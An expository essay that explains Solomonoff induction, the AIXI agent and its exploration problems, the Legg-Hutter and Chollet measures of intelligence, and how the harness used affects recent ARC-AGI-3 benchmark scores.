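A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million, because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it. Most strings are like the coin tosses. Among strings of any given length, at most one in 1,024 has a program ten or more bits shorter than itself, because there are too few programs that short.

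Solomonoff's universal prior, M(x), is the probability that the computer's output begins with x if someone chooses the program by tossing a fair coin for each bit. A particular program of length l comes up with probability 2^−l, so

M(x) = Σ 2^−length(p),

where the sum covers every program p whose output begins with x, not counting programs with unnecessary bits at the end. As Hutter (2003), in *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors*, explains, this combines Occam's razor with a principle he credits to Epicurus, that one should keep every theory that fits the observations. All programs that fit contribute to the sum, but ten extra bits reduce a program's contribution by a factor of 1,024.

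To make predictions, the method goes through these steps:

1. Write the observations so far as a string of bits, x.
2. Find all the programs whose output begins with x, and give each a weight of 2^−length.
3. Add up the weights of the programs that output a 0 next, which gives M(x0), and of those that output a 1 next, which gives M(x1).
4. Predict a 1 with probability M(x1) / M(x).
5. When the next bit arrives, discard the programs that got it wrong and start again.

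Suppose the data are ten zeros and only two programs fit. One is 10 bits long and prints zeros forever. The other is 16 bits long and prints ten zeros followed by endless ones. The shorter program has 2^6 = 64 times the weight of the longer one, so the probability of another zero is 64/65, or about 98%. If the next bit is a 1, the shorter program is ruled out and the longer one makes all further predictions.

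In the full theory, infinitely many programs fit any data. Some of them print ten zeros and then nothing, so the probabilities that the next digit is 0 or 1 add up to slightly less than 1. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) regards this as a real defect in terms of probability theory, but rescaling can repair it.

### How fast it learns

Programs can also describe random processes, such as a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. Up to a constant factor, M is the same as a mixture of all computable random processes, in which a process ν has weight 2^−K(ν). (The mixture also includes the defective processes that may stop producing output.) Let μ be the process that really generates the data. Because μ is part of the mixture, for every string x

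M(x) ≥ c · 2^−K(μ) · μ(x),

where the constant c does not depend on x or μ.

The error bound follows from this inequality. Score each prediction by its log loss, the number of times you have to halve 1 to get the probability that the predictor gave to what happened. A predictor that gave it a probability of 1/8 loses 3 bits. Taking logarithms of the inequality shows that, over the whole sequence, M loses at most K(μ) bits more than a predictor that knew μ from the beginning, plus a constant. A standard result in information theory turns extra loss into error: the squared difference between the predicted and the true probability is at most (ln 2)/2 times the expected extra loss in bits. Adding this up over all time steps gives Solomonoff's bound, which he proved in 1978:

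total expected squared error ≤ (ln 2 / 2) · K(μ) + constant.

For a process with a 100-bit description, this comes to about 35 plus the constant, however long the sequence is. An error of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the total, so, ignoring the constant, the predictor can expect at most about 140 errors of that size or larger over all time, and at most about 3,500 of 0.1 or larger. The bound does not limit when the errors occur. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* (Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber, 2007) gives a similar limit for a sequence with no randomness. The probabilities that M gives to wrong bits add up to at most K(μ) · ln 2, or about 69 for a 100-bit process.

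Solomonoff induction is consistent with No Free Lunch because it does well only on processes with short descriptions, and the overwhelming majority of strings have none. It is also incomputable. Computing K(x) requires knowing which shorter programs eventually output x, and Turing proved that no general method can determine this. Running more programs for longer improves the lower bound on M(x), but nobody can say how close a given bound is to the true value.

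### Which computer?

A program that is short in one programming language may be long in another, so K(x) depends on the choice of U. The invariance theorem limits the difference by showing that, for any two universal computers U and V, there is a constant c such that every string's complexity on U is at most its complexity on V plus c. The constant is the length of an interpreter, a program that allows U to run programs written for V. If the interpreter is 1,000 bits long, no string's complexity on U exceeds its complexity on V by more than 1,000 bits.

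An extra 1,000 bits hardly matter when a string's shortest program has a billion, but many learning problems are much smaller. A program's weight also falls exponentially with its length, so 1,000 extra bits can reduce it by a factor of 2^1,000. A process that takes 100 bits to describe on V may take 1,100 on U, which raises the error bound from about 35 to about 381.

The constant can also be far larger than 1,000. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, points out that the theorem fixes the two computers and then lets the string vary. If you fix the string first and then choose the computers, the difference can be any size, because you can always design a computer that outputs an enormous string when given a very short command.

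Neth shows how this affects predictions. On a "natural" computer, the program for endless zeros is shorter than the program for ten zeros followed by ones. On a "gruesome" computer, the program for endless zeros is longer. If the two programs in the example above swap lengths, a 1 becomes about 98% likely after the same ten zeros. "Gruesome" alludes to the philosopher Nelson Goodman's word "grue", which describes a thing that is either green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue. In a language where "grue" is a basic word, the hypothesis that every emerald is green is more complicated than the hypothesis that every emerald is grue.

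Defenders usually reply that the choice of computer matters only for a while. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that predictions depend less and less on U as the data grow. They add that a learner can put everything science already knows in front of a new sequence, so that it never has to predict from a short one. A theorem supports the first claim. Each universal prior gives every string at least a constant fraction of the probability that any other universal prior gives it, and under that condition their predictions almost certainly converge. This is a good reply for a learner with a large record, but it doesn't help one that has seen only ten zeros and has to predict now. Rathmanner and Hutter also promote Solomonoff induction as a "gold standard" for induction, and McGregor (2014) disputes that status too in *Natural Descriptions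 and Anthropic Bias*.

Averaging over all universal computers still requires an arbitrary choice, because each computer needs a weight, and choosing the weights is as arbitrary as choosing a single computer. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) proves that such averages give exactly the same class of priors as choosing one computer at a time.

### What computable learners miss

Neth's main objection concerns incomputability. Since nobody can run Solomonoff induction, its defenders suggest using computable approximations, but these may not converge.

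The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1963 that no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern. For any such predictor, we can build a sequence by checking, at each step, which bit the predictor considers more likely and writing down the other one. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, yet the predictor never gives the next bit a probability above one half. In one respect this limit is more severe than No Free Lunch, which counts mostly patternless functions. Even if every sequence in the world comes from a program, no learner that can actually run will learn all of them.

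Different predictors fail on different sequences. A predictor that gives every bit a probability of 50% never learns to predict a sequence of zeros, which other predictors learn easily. Two approximations of M could therefore disagree forever, and Neth cites a theorem under which more shared data may even move them towards complete disagreement. He concludes that defenders have to choose between an ideal that converges but that nobody can use, and usable methods whose predictions may always depend on their arbitrary starting points.

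Sterkenburg doubts that simplicity plays any role in the theory. M learns every computable process because it gives each one some positive weight. Any other positive weights would also give an error bound, with log₂(1/weight) in place of K(μ). In his view, advice to approximate Solomonoff induction is little more than advice to consider as many hypotheses as possible. He thinks designers would do better to ask what bias their algorithm has and what kind of data suits it.

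The weights affect speed, since a process with a tiny weight may take a very long time to learn. But they must add up to at most 1, so a learner can be quick on some processes only by being slow on others. Choosing which processes to favour is the same problem that arises under No Free Lunch.

### Simplicity from a vantage point

Ebtekar and colleagues abandon absolute simplicity, accepting that any prior amounts to a preference for simplicity in some language. They replace it with accessibility, which depends on how short a set of directions a learner needs to find something, given the information it already has (its "vantage point"). A learner without a copy of *Hamlet* needs directions that contain the text itself, perhaps compressed. Someone with internet access needs only a download command, and someone who has memorised the play needs only its title.

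Formally, the universal computer gets a second input, q, which holds everything the learner can look up. For an AI system with a command line and a network connection, q would include its own code, the software on its disk and a snapshot of the web. The new prior, M^q(x), is the probability that a random program with access to q produces x. A long program that is already on the web now counts as short, because a short program can fetch it.

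Their main theorem compares M^q with a rival predictor whose code is p. On any data x,

loss of M^q − loss of the rival ≤ I_q(p : x) + constant.

The left side is the regret in log loss. The term I_q(p : x) is the information that p contains about x beyond what q contains. For a learner that has q, the complexity of x is log₂(1/M^q(x)), and I_q(p : x) is the number of bits by which access to p reduces it.

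Suppose x records whether each of 1,000 shares will rise tomorrow. A rival with the answers written into its code loses nothing, while M^q may lose about 1,000 bits. The theorem allows this because the rival's code contains 1,000 bits of information about x. Suppose instead that an engineer trains a rival today on public price data. Her training program is short and its data are in q, so the rival's code contains almost no information about x that is not already in q, and M^q can do only slightly worse. Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that a short program is very unlikely to create much new information about x, even if it uses random numbers. They assume that all physical processes, including engineers, are computable, so this limit applies to the engineer too.

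The idea also helps explain the 19-number example. A learner can easily single out f₁(x) = x after the first observation, f(4) = 4. It could single out f₂ that early only if its code contained information equivalent to the other two examples, which it has not yet seen. This reasonably explains why the class of odd cubics looks specially chosen.

The theorem does not necessarily justify the bias. Ebtekar and colleagues note that if q is finite, someone can build it into another universal computer, and their method is then ordinary Solomonoff induction on that computer. The theorem also holds for gruesome computers. In the example with ten zeros, a learner with the gruesome weights gives an eleventh zero a probability of 1/65, so it loses about 6 bits when the zero arrives, which is the difference in length between the two programs. The gruesome program then drops out, and the learner predicts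 zeros from then on. So the theorem limits how much a learner can lose from a bad bias if it also has access to a better one, but it does not identify which bias is bad.

The theorem therefore moves the bias from the choice of computer to the information the learner can look up. This is an improvement because the choice of computer was arbitrary, whereas what a learner can look up is a fact about its situation. If q contains interpreters for all the usual languages, switching between them adds only a few bits. The theorem also supports a weaker kind of justification, since it gives a reason to use M^q but not to believe its predictions. Solomonoff's bound is small only if the world is simple, which no amount of prior information can guarantee. The new bound is small if the rival uses no special information. Ebtekar and colleagues concede that M^q may predict badly, but in that case every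 rival the learner could realistically have built would have done about as badly.

They say the only known answer to the meta version of No Free Lunch comes from algorithmic information theory. This seems too strong, because Schurz's meta-induction offers the same kind of comparative guarantee. Its guarantee covers a much smaller pool of prediction methods, but it can be run, unlike M^q. Putnam showed that any computable substitute for M^q fails to learn some computable pattern.

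The guarantee also depends on log loss, which lets an uncertain predictor hedge by answering 50%. If the predictor instead has to name the next bit and loses one point for each mistake, Putnam's construction gives a sequence on which M^q gets every bit wrong. A program that always answers 0 or one that always answers 1 will be right at least half the time on that sequence, even though neither contains any information about it, so the bound fails. Ebtekar and colleagues doubt that such a sequence would arise naturally, because constructing it requires M^q, which is incomputable, but they have not yet proved a replacement bound. This matters for agents because they usually have to commit to one action.

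## How would an ideal agent act in a world it does not know?

A predictor receives the next bit of data whatever it guessed, so the data eventually rule out its wrong hypotheses. But an agent's data depend on its actions. If the cleaning robot never drives up to the stairs, it will never find out whether it can climb them. Besides predicting well, an agent has to decide when finding something out is worth the time and risk.

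AIXI is an ideal agent that combines Solomonoff induction with planning. Hutter introduced it in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). It considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Nobody can run it, but Hutter's first aim was to define the problem. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), he remarks that with unlimited computing power, playing perfect chess would be trivial but driving a car would not, because nobody has specified exactly what the driving program should compute.

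### Building AIXI

An agent that knows its environment only has to plan. Suppose the robot has an exact simulator of the flat and will run for m steps. For every situation it could be in at the last step, it finds the action with the highest expected reward. This gives the value of each of those situations, so the robot can find the best action for every situation one step earlier, and so on back to the present.

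AIXI does the same without knowing which simulator is the right one. At each step k, it does the following:

1. It weights programs by their length and discards those that contradict its history, as in Solomonoff induction. Here, however, each program q reads the agent's actions and outputs observations and rewards, so it describes a possible world.
2. It considers every plan up to step m. A plan gives an action for each series of observations and rewards that might come, so it can include "try the stairs, and turn back if the wheels slip". AIXI averages each plan's total reward over the remaining programs.
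3. It takes the first action of the best plan, receives the next observation and reward, and starts again.

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes all this in one line:

aₖ := arg max_{aₖ} Σ_{oₖrₖ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{oₘrₘ} [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ_{q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ} 2^−length(q)

- aₖ is the action at step k, and oₖ and rₖ are the observation and reward that follow it. The last step that counts is m, the horizon.
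- U is the universal computer, and q is a program for it. The condition U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ means that q, given these actions, outputs exactly these observations and rewards.
- The last sum adds up the weights of all the programs that meet this condition. The series includes the real observations and rewards from steps 1 to k − 1, so programs that contradict the past drop out.
- The square brackets contain the total reward from now to the horizon.
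- Each of the other sums covers everything the world might do at one step, and each "max" picks the best action at that step. They alternate because the agent sees the result of one action before it chooses the next.
- "Arg max" means the action that achieves the maximum, not the maximum itself.

The weights of the remaining programs do not add up to 1. Dividing by their total would turn them into probabilities, but this would scale the value of every action by the same factor, so the formula omits this step. As in Solomonoff induction, the mixture already covers worlds with chance events.

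The formula leaves open the choice of U and of the horizon m, which cannot simply be infinite. Hutter imagines an agent that can work for n days in a row and then take n² days of holiday, with a reward of 1 for each day off. If it has 110 days, it should work for 10 and rest for 100. If there is no last day, one more day of work always earns a longer holiday, so the agent works forever and gets no reward. The usual alternative is discounting, which multiplies the reward at step k by γ^k for some γ below 1. With γ = 0.99, the agent in effect looks about 100 steps ahead.

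### A choice between two actions

Suppose only two possible worlds fit the agent's history, the first with a 3-bit program and the second with a 5-bit program. Action A always gives a reward of 0.5 in both worlds. Action B gives a reward of 0 in the first world and 1 in the second. The prior weights are 1/8 and 1/32, so the first world has a probability of 0.8 and the second 0.2.

An agent with one step left should choose A, because B has an expected reward of only 0.2. Over m steps, always choosing A yields 0.5m. The agent could instead try B once and then stay with whichever action is better. If it is in the second world, B pays 1 and the agent continues with it for a total of m. If it is in the first, B pays 0 and the agent takes A for the other m − 1 steps. The expected total is

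0.2m + 0.8 × 0.5(m − 1) = 0.6m − 0.4.

Trying B yields more on average than always choosing A when more than four steps remain. With ten steps left, trying B yields 5.6 on average and always choosing A yields 5. Each step of delay lowers the average total by 0.1 because it leaves less time to use the result, so AIXI tries B immediately.

Many practical learning algorithms need an exploration bonus, an extra reward for visiting unfamiliar situations. AIXI explores without one because information raises its expected future reward. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, point out that AIXI therefore explores only where it expects the results to be useful. A novelty bonus could keep an agent in front of a screen of random noise, which is always new.

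### What the optimality theorem guarantees

For a given computer and horizon, no agent has a higher expected total reward than AIXI, where the expectation covers all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. But another agent can get more reward in a particular environment. In the first world of the example, an agent that always chose A would do better than AIXI, which loses half a point by trying B.

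No agent could be the best in every world. Hutter describes two worlds in which the first action decides all later rewards. In one, action 1 leads to a reward of 1 at every step ("heaven") and action 0 to a reward of 0 at every step ("hell"). In the other, the results are reversed. Whatever an agent does first, it ends up in hell in one of the two worlds.

The theorem is nearly true by definition, because AIXI is the policy that maximises this average. The theorem's value depends on whether the prior is sensible, so several researchers have looked for guarantees that hold in each environment separately.

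No error bound like Solomonoff's holds for agents. Suppose a door opens with a patternless 20-bit code, one of about a million possibilities. A predictor that guesses the code bit by bit, and sees the correct bit after each guess, makes at most about 20 mistakes. An agent at the keypad learns only that its last code was wrong, so in the worst case it makes about a million mistakes, whatever its method.

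Hutter also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This does not set AIXI apart, because Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that every policy is Pareto optimal when the class contains all computable environments. Even a robot that never moves is Pareto optimal. Any rival that sometimes moves must do so for the first time at some moment. Some computable environment is identical up to that moment, then gives a reward of 1 forever to an agent that stays still and 0 forever to one that moves. The rival does worse than the robot there, so it does not do at least as well in every environment.

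### Why exploration can stop too soon

Hutter originally expected AIXI to learn to act optimally in every practically relevant environment. In *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, he suggested that most problems of balancing exploration against reward would vanish with a long enough horizon or a general enough prior.

*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines two versions of this goal. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of the class, its expected future reward approaches that of the best policy for that environment. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if this is true on average over time, so it may keep making bad mistakes as long as they take up a shrinking share of its time. Lattimore and Hutter report that Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior,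 including AIXI, is even weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, because such an agent eventually stops exploring.

This can happen in a variation on the example. Suppose B pays 0 at first but may switch permanently to paying 1 at some later step. There is one such world for each starting step, and their prior weights add up to a finite total. Whenever the agent tries B and gets 0, it rules out all the worlds in which B would have started by then. With each failed test, the probability that B will start later gets closer to zero. If the agent looks ten steps ahead, a successful test gains at most 5 points and a failed one loses 0.5, so testing is not worthwhile once this probability is below 1/11. From then on the agent always chooses A, so it never finds out if B starts to pay.

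The agent is right to stop exploring, judged by expected reward. The result surprised Lattimore and Hutter because people normally assume that a Bayesian agent balances exploration and reward in a principled way. It does, but it can still miss a better action forever.

Lattimore and Hutter also proved that no deterministic agent can be strongly asymptotically optimal, at least with a computable discount function. Suppose "up" pays 0.5 and "down" pays 0. An agent that becomes optimal in this world must eventually stop making long runs of downs. In a second world, a long run of downs after that point unlocks a reward of 1 at every step. The agent never makes such a run, so it can't tell the two worlds apart, and its value in the second stays at or below 0.5, while a more patient policy would achieve at least 0.75.

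### A bad choice of computer

The agent in Orseau's proof may explore for a long time before it stops. Leike and Hutter showed that, with an unlucky choice of universal computer, AIXI may never explore at all.

Add a third world to the original example. A pays 0.5 in this world too, but if the agent ever takes B, every later reward is 0, and so is the reward for B itself. Suppose this world has a 1-bit program on the chosen computer. The three weights are then 1/8, 1/32 and 1/2, which correspond to probabilities of 4/21, 1/21 and 16/21. Trying B once now has an expected total of

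(4/21) × 0.5(m − 1) + (1/21) × m = (3m − 2)/21,

or about 0.14m, against 0.5m for always choosing A. A longer horizon no longer helps, because the gap grows with m. Experience does not help either. All three worlds give the same reward for A, so the probabilities stay where they are however long the agent goes on taking it. If the second world is the real one, the agent earns 0.5 per step forever when it could have had 1.

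Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior, and they proved that there is one for every computable policy π, however foolish. They start with an ordinary universal mixture ξ and construct an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ while the agent follows π, but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first deviation. They then mix the two, with weights of 1/2 for ν and ε/2 for ξ, for a small ε. The result is still a universal prior because every computable environment keeps some weight. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ make the same predictions, so no observation can change their relative weights. Deviating can earn a reward only if ξ is right, which has a probability of ε/(1 + ε). If rewards are between 0 and 1, the expected reward after deviating is therefore less than ε per step, and the agent follows π as long as it expects π to earn more than that.

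For example, suppose an agent gets 1 point for each bit it predicts correctly, and π gets every third bit right. With the dogmatic prior for π, AIXI does worse than an agent that tosses a coin. Only an extremely short horizon prevents this, because an agent that cares only about its next reward has no reason to avoid hell later.

The bias needed is small. With ε = 0.01, the bad computer can run any program written for the ordinary one if the program is made 7 bits longer. For a predictor, 7 bits would add only about 2.4 to Solomonoff's bound on total squared error. The usual defence of Solomonoff induction, that more data make the choice of computer matter less, fails for AIXI. Letting the agent read a library first would not help either, because if reading is part of π, ν supplies the same books as ξ, and the books give the agent no evidence against ν.

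Leike and Hutter also constructed a computer on which every policy is optimal for an agent with a fixed lifetime. Each program begins with a string of random bits that scrambles the agent's actions. All the strings are equally likely, so every sequence of actions has the same expected result.

These computers are contrived, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a "natural" computer that would exclude them. Requiring short translations to and from some reference computer only moves the arbitrary choice to the reference computer. The results also depend on how wide the class of environments is. A Bayesian agent does become optimal if its horizon keeps growing, the world has finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, and the agent can always reach any state from any other.

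Even with a dogmatic prior, AIXI's estimate of its own policy's value converges to the true value, but AIXI may never learn the value of actions it does not take.

### Agents that keep exploring

The obvious fix is to make the agent explore more than its expected reward justifies. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) analyses a method that William Thompson proposed for simpler problems in 1933. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current probabilities and follows the best policy for that environment for one horizon. It then updates the probabilities and draws again.

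In the three-world example, A is the best action in the first and third worlds, and B is the best in the second. Each draw has a 1/21 chance of picking the second world, so the agent tries B after about 21 draws on average. If the second world is the real one, the agent earns 1 per step from then on, and the dogmatic prior has only delayed it. More generally, Leike and colleagues proved that in any environment in the class, the expected difference between the agent's value and the best possible value goes to zero, though they could not say how fast.

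But if the third world is the real one, the agent's choice has left it with rewards of 0 forever. The theorem still holds, because it compares the agent with the best policy from its present position, and in hell all policies are equally good. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) makes the same point with an agent that destroys itself at the first step and still counts as asymptotically optimal. Leike and colleagues add that any asymptotically optimal agent has to explore all the traps, since they might contain treasure.

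Regret is a stricter standard, because it compares the agent's total reward with what the best policy would have earned from the beginning. Leike and colleagues proved that the average regret per step of Thompson sampling goes to zero if the agent can recover from its mistakes and the discounting meets mild conditions. No agent can guarantee this in an environment with traps.

Thompson sampling can also be wasteful where there are no traps. Suppose a gambling machine has 1,001 arms. The first always pays 0.99, one of the others always pays 1, and the rest pay 0. Over 1,000 pulls, an agent that maximises expected reward stays with the first arm and earns 10 points less than someone who knows the best arm. Thompson sampling only pulls arms that could be the one that pays 1, so it never pulls the first. It tries about 500 arms on average before it finds the best one, which loses it about 500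 points.

Other repairs have similar drawbacks. BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore designed in 2013, adds periods in which the agent seeks as much information as it can. It is weakly asymptotically optimal, but Leike and Hutter note that it must take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. The 2019 paper presents Inq, an agent that is strongly asymptotically optimal if its horizon is bounded. This is consistent with Lattimore and Hutter's impossibility proof, which covers only deterministic agents.

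The newest proposal, *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026), describes an agent called AIQI that does not plan. It predicts its future reward directly from its history and the action it is considering. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but with a small probability τ it picks one at random. The paper proves that AIQI comes as close to optimal as its designers like in the long run if its hypotheses include the correct description of its future rewards, which is a demanding condition. This is the first such proof for an agent with no explicit model of the environment. It is compatible with the theorem of Richens and colleagues that general agents contain world models, because that theorem applies to agents that must reach many different goals, while AIQI maximises a single reward.

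But the random actions never stop. With two actions and τ = 0.01, AIQI has at least a 0.5% chance of taking B at each step, so it has a more than 99% chance of taking B at least once over 1,000 steps.

In the third world, the dogmatic agent is the one that does well. An agent cannot tell whether its fear of B is justified without trying B or learning about it some other way. Exploring more makes an agent less likely to miss opportunities but more likely to fall into traps, and the right amount of exploration depends on how common each of them is.

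### What an ideal that nobody can run is good for

Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *On the Computability of AIXI* that, in general, no program can compute AIXI's exact actions, even if it can revise its answer any finite number of times before settling on one. Such a program can compute the actions of an agent whose expected reward is within any chosen margin of AIXI's, but nobody can tell when it has made its last revision.

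Hutter nevertheless calls AIXI a gold standard for practical programs to aim at, and Genewein and colleagues, including Hutter, use it as an upper limit on machine intelligence. Such a limit applies to all systems, while extrapolating from present ones could be misleading if later ones are very different. The group compares the theory to thermodynamics, which does not tell engineers how to build a modern engine.

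The comparison is a little too generous to AIXI, because a heat engine's maximum efficiency depends on measurable temperatures, while AIXI's behaviour depends on an arbitrary choice of computer. Leike and Hutter therefore regard AIXI as a relative theory of intelligence, but say it may still serve as a gold standard.

A better reason to study AIXI is that it separates the problems that more computing power could solve from those it could not. An agent with a dogmatic prior has unlimited computing power and makes no errors of reasoning, yet it can do worse than choosing by coin flip. So if a real system fails to try something useful, a faster processor may not help, and its designers may have to change its prior, its horizon or the information it receives.

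Genewein and colleagues suggest choosing the prior by training a predictor on as much data from interesting sources as possible. This would not help an agent whose prior someone had rigged as in Leike and Hutter's proof, but with a more ordinary prior, it could reduce the need for dangerous experiments. For example, a robot could learn about falls on staircases from records of other robots, without falling itself.

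## Can generality be measured?

If one system can be more general than another, there should be a way to tell which is more general. Measuring this requires choosing a set of tasks, deciding how much each one counts, and defining good performance, so a measure can look objective and still depend heavily on its designer's choices. Counting the tasks each system can do won't work, because the count depends on how the tasks are divided. Cleaning 1,000 flats could count as one task or as 1,000.

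### The Legg-Hutter score

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) wanted a measure that would work for people, dogs, flies, robots and programs without bodies. They rejected anything like IQ, which only compares a person with other people. They wanted an absolute scale because some machines might perform many orders of magnitude better than others, and the typical machine keeps improving. They were also wary of tests that suit one kind of mind. Rats learn some relationships much more easily by smell than through their other senses, so an experimenter who used only pictures would underrate them. Memory tasks that once seemed a hallmark of human intelligence are trivial for a computer.

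Experimenters can't explain a test to a rat, so they give it food when it does the right thing. Legg and Hutter test machines in the same way, with rewards from the environment. They note the drawback that a subject may fail because it can't do the task or because it hasn't worked out what the task is.

The Legg-Hutter score of a policy π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) · V(π, μ),

where the sum covers every computable environment μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect in μ, on a scale where the total never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that simulates μ, so each extra bit halves an environment's weight. AIXI maximises this sum, which gives it the highest possible score.

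Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 2, 4 and 6 bits and weights of 1/4, 1/16 and 1/64. A generalist earns half the possible reward in each environment, and two specialists each earn all of it in one environment and none in the others.

| Agent | Reward at 2 bits | Reward at 4 bits | Reward at 6 bits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.164 |
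| Specialist in the most complex world | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.016 |
| Specialist in the simplest world | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

An agent that can do only one thing ranks first, and the generalist would have to earn more than about 0.76 in every environment to overtake it.

The problem remains even with infinitely many environments. The weights add up to at most 1, so some finite list of environments accounts for all but 0.01 of the total weight. An agent that plans optimally for the environments on that list and ignores all others scores within 0.01 of AIXI. The list might be enormously long, and an agent that could handle all of it might be broad by any ordinary standard. But beyond some point, learning to handle more environments adds almost nothing to the score.

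Complexity is also different from difficulty. The rules of Go fit into a short program, although playing well is hard. A room with a long random pattern on its wallpaper takes many bits to describe but may be easy to clean. The weights also depend on which universal computer is used. On a different one, the three complexities could be 6, 4 and 2, and the two specialists would swap scores.

Nobody can compute K in general, so a practical test needs a substitute. Shane Legg and Joel Veness published one in 2011. They used random programs in a very small programming language as environments and averaged an agent's rewards over the sample. Short programs turn up more often, which roughly reproduces the weighting without computing K. José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe had proposed the Anytime Universal Intelligence Test a year earlier. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of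 AGI* (2026), the test measures how well an agent adapts in automatically generated environments, and it can accommodate agents of different speeds and levels. Both approaches require choosing how to generate the environments, and a different choice could change how agents rank.

### Learning speed instead of skill

Suppose two cleaning robots can both operate a new kind of dishwasher. One learned in ten minutes, while the other needed 10,000 practice runs and a manual its engineers had programmed into it. Both would get the same score on a test of skill.

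In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that skill alone reveals little about intelligence, because developers can raise it as much as they like by adding training data or built-in knowledge. He proposed measuring skill-acquisition efficiency, which is how much skill a system gains on new tasks for a given amount of prior knowledge and experience. A system gets more credit for tasks that differ more from what it already knows. Chollet's formula uses Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can compute it exactly, and in practice researchers use his ARC-AGI tests.

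The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The first two versions consist of puzzles with coloured grids. The solver sees a few examples of a grid before and after a change, infers the rule, and applies it to a new grid. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and consists of games.

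### Games without instructions

At each turn of an ARC-AGI-3 game, the player receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and a list of permitted actions. As Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, nobody tells the player which cells form an object, what the rules are, or how to win. One game is a kind of maze with guards and moving patrols, and the player has to discover how the patrols move before planning a route around them. To succeed, the player therefore has to explore, build a model that predicts what will happen, guess the goal, and plan.

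ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. The human baseline for each level of each game is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed that level. This excludes anyone who failed, so on a hard level the baseline may reflect better-than-average players. An agent scores 100% only if it completes every level of every game in no more actions than the baseline. Counting actions penalises a program that tries one sequence of moves after another until something works. ARC Prize also keeps some games hidden so that systems cannot memorise them.

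When the test came out, every leading model scored below 1%, The Decoder reported. Its creators took these scores as a sign of how far AI remained from human adaptability. By July, the best verified score on the hidden games was still only 7.78%, from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's researchers were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol struggled with ARC-AGI-3, because it had already solved long-standing problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the difficulty to memory. In ARC Prize's set-up, the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. When OpenAI let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense long conversations, its score tripled. With these settings, it completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

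The July score was therefore a poor measure of both the model's ability to learn and its general intelligence.

### One model, two scores

A harness is the software that connects a model to a task. It passes observations to the model and actions back, and determines what the model can remember between turns. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses. The model's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness, in which it depends on its own notes. It scored 99.9% with a "provider adapter", which preserves its hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes the test as saturated.

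ARC Prize released further results on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100%, again with an adapter.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the best score with the standard harness, at 81.2%, so the choice of harness affects comparisons between companies as well as the scores themselves.

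*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) gives the harness too much credit, because the adapter only preserves the model's own work and adds no knowledge of the games. The standard harness is like an exam in which a person forgets everything after each move except what she has written down, so a bad result might mean that she reasons badly or that she takes bad notes. Astra scored at least 96.7% with the adapter at every reasoning-effort setting, including none, but only 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness. This suggests that Astra could work out the games and mainly had trouble keeping track of what it had found.

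ARC Prize still thinks a future AGI should be able to manage with the standard harness, which gives all companies' models the same conditions. This requirement is reasonable for comparing models but less so as a condition for generality, because people can remember things for ten seconds without writing them down.

Other harnesses give a model much more help. Zeng and colleagues built one called Schema, which makes the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. On the public games, it raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.33% to 95.35%. A combination of Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 reached 99%. For both results, Zeng and colleagues used a stronger model or setting to rerun every game that scored below 80, and kept the better score.

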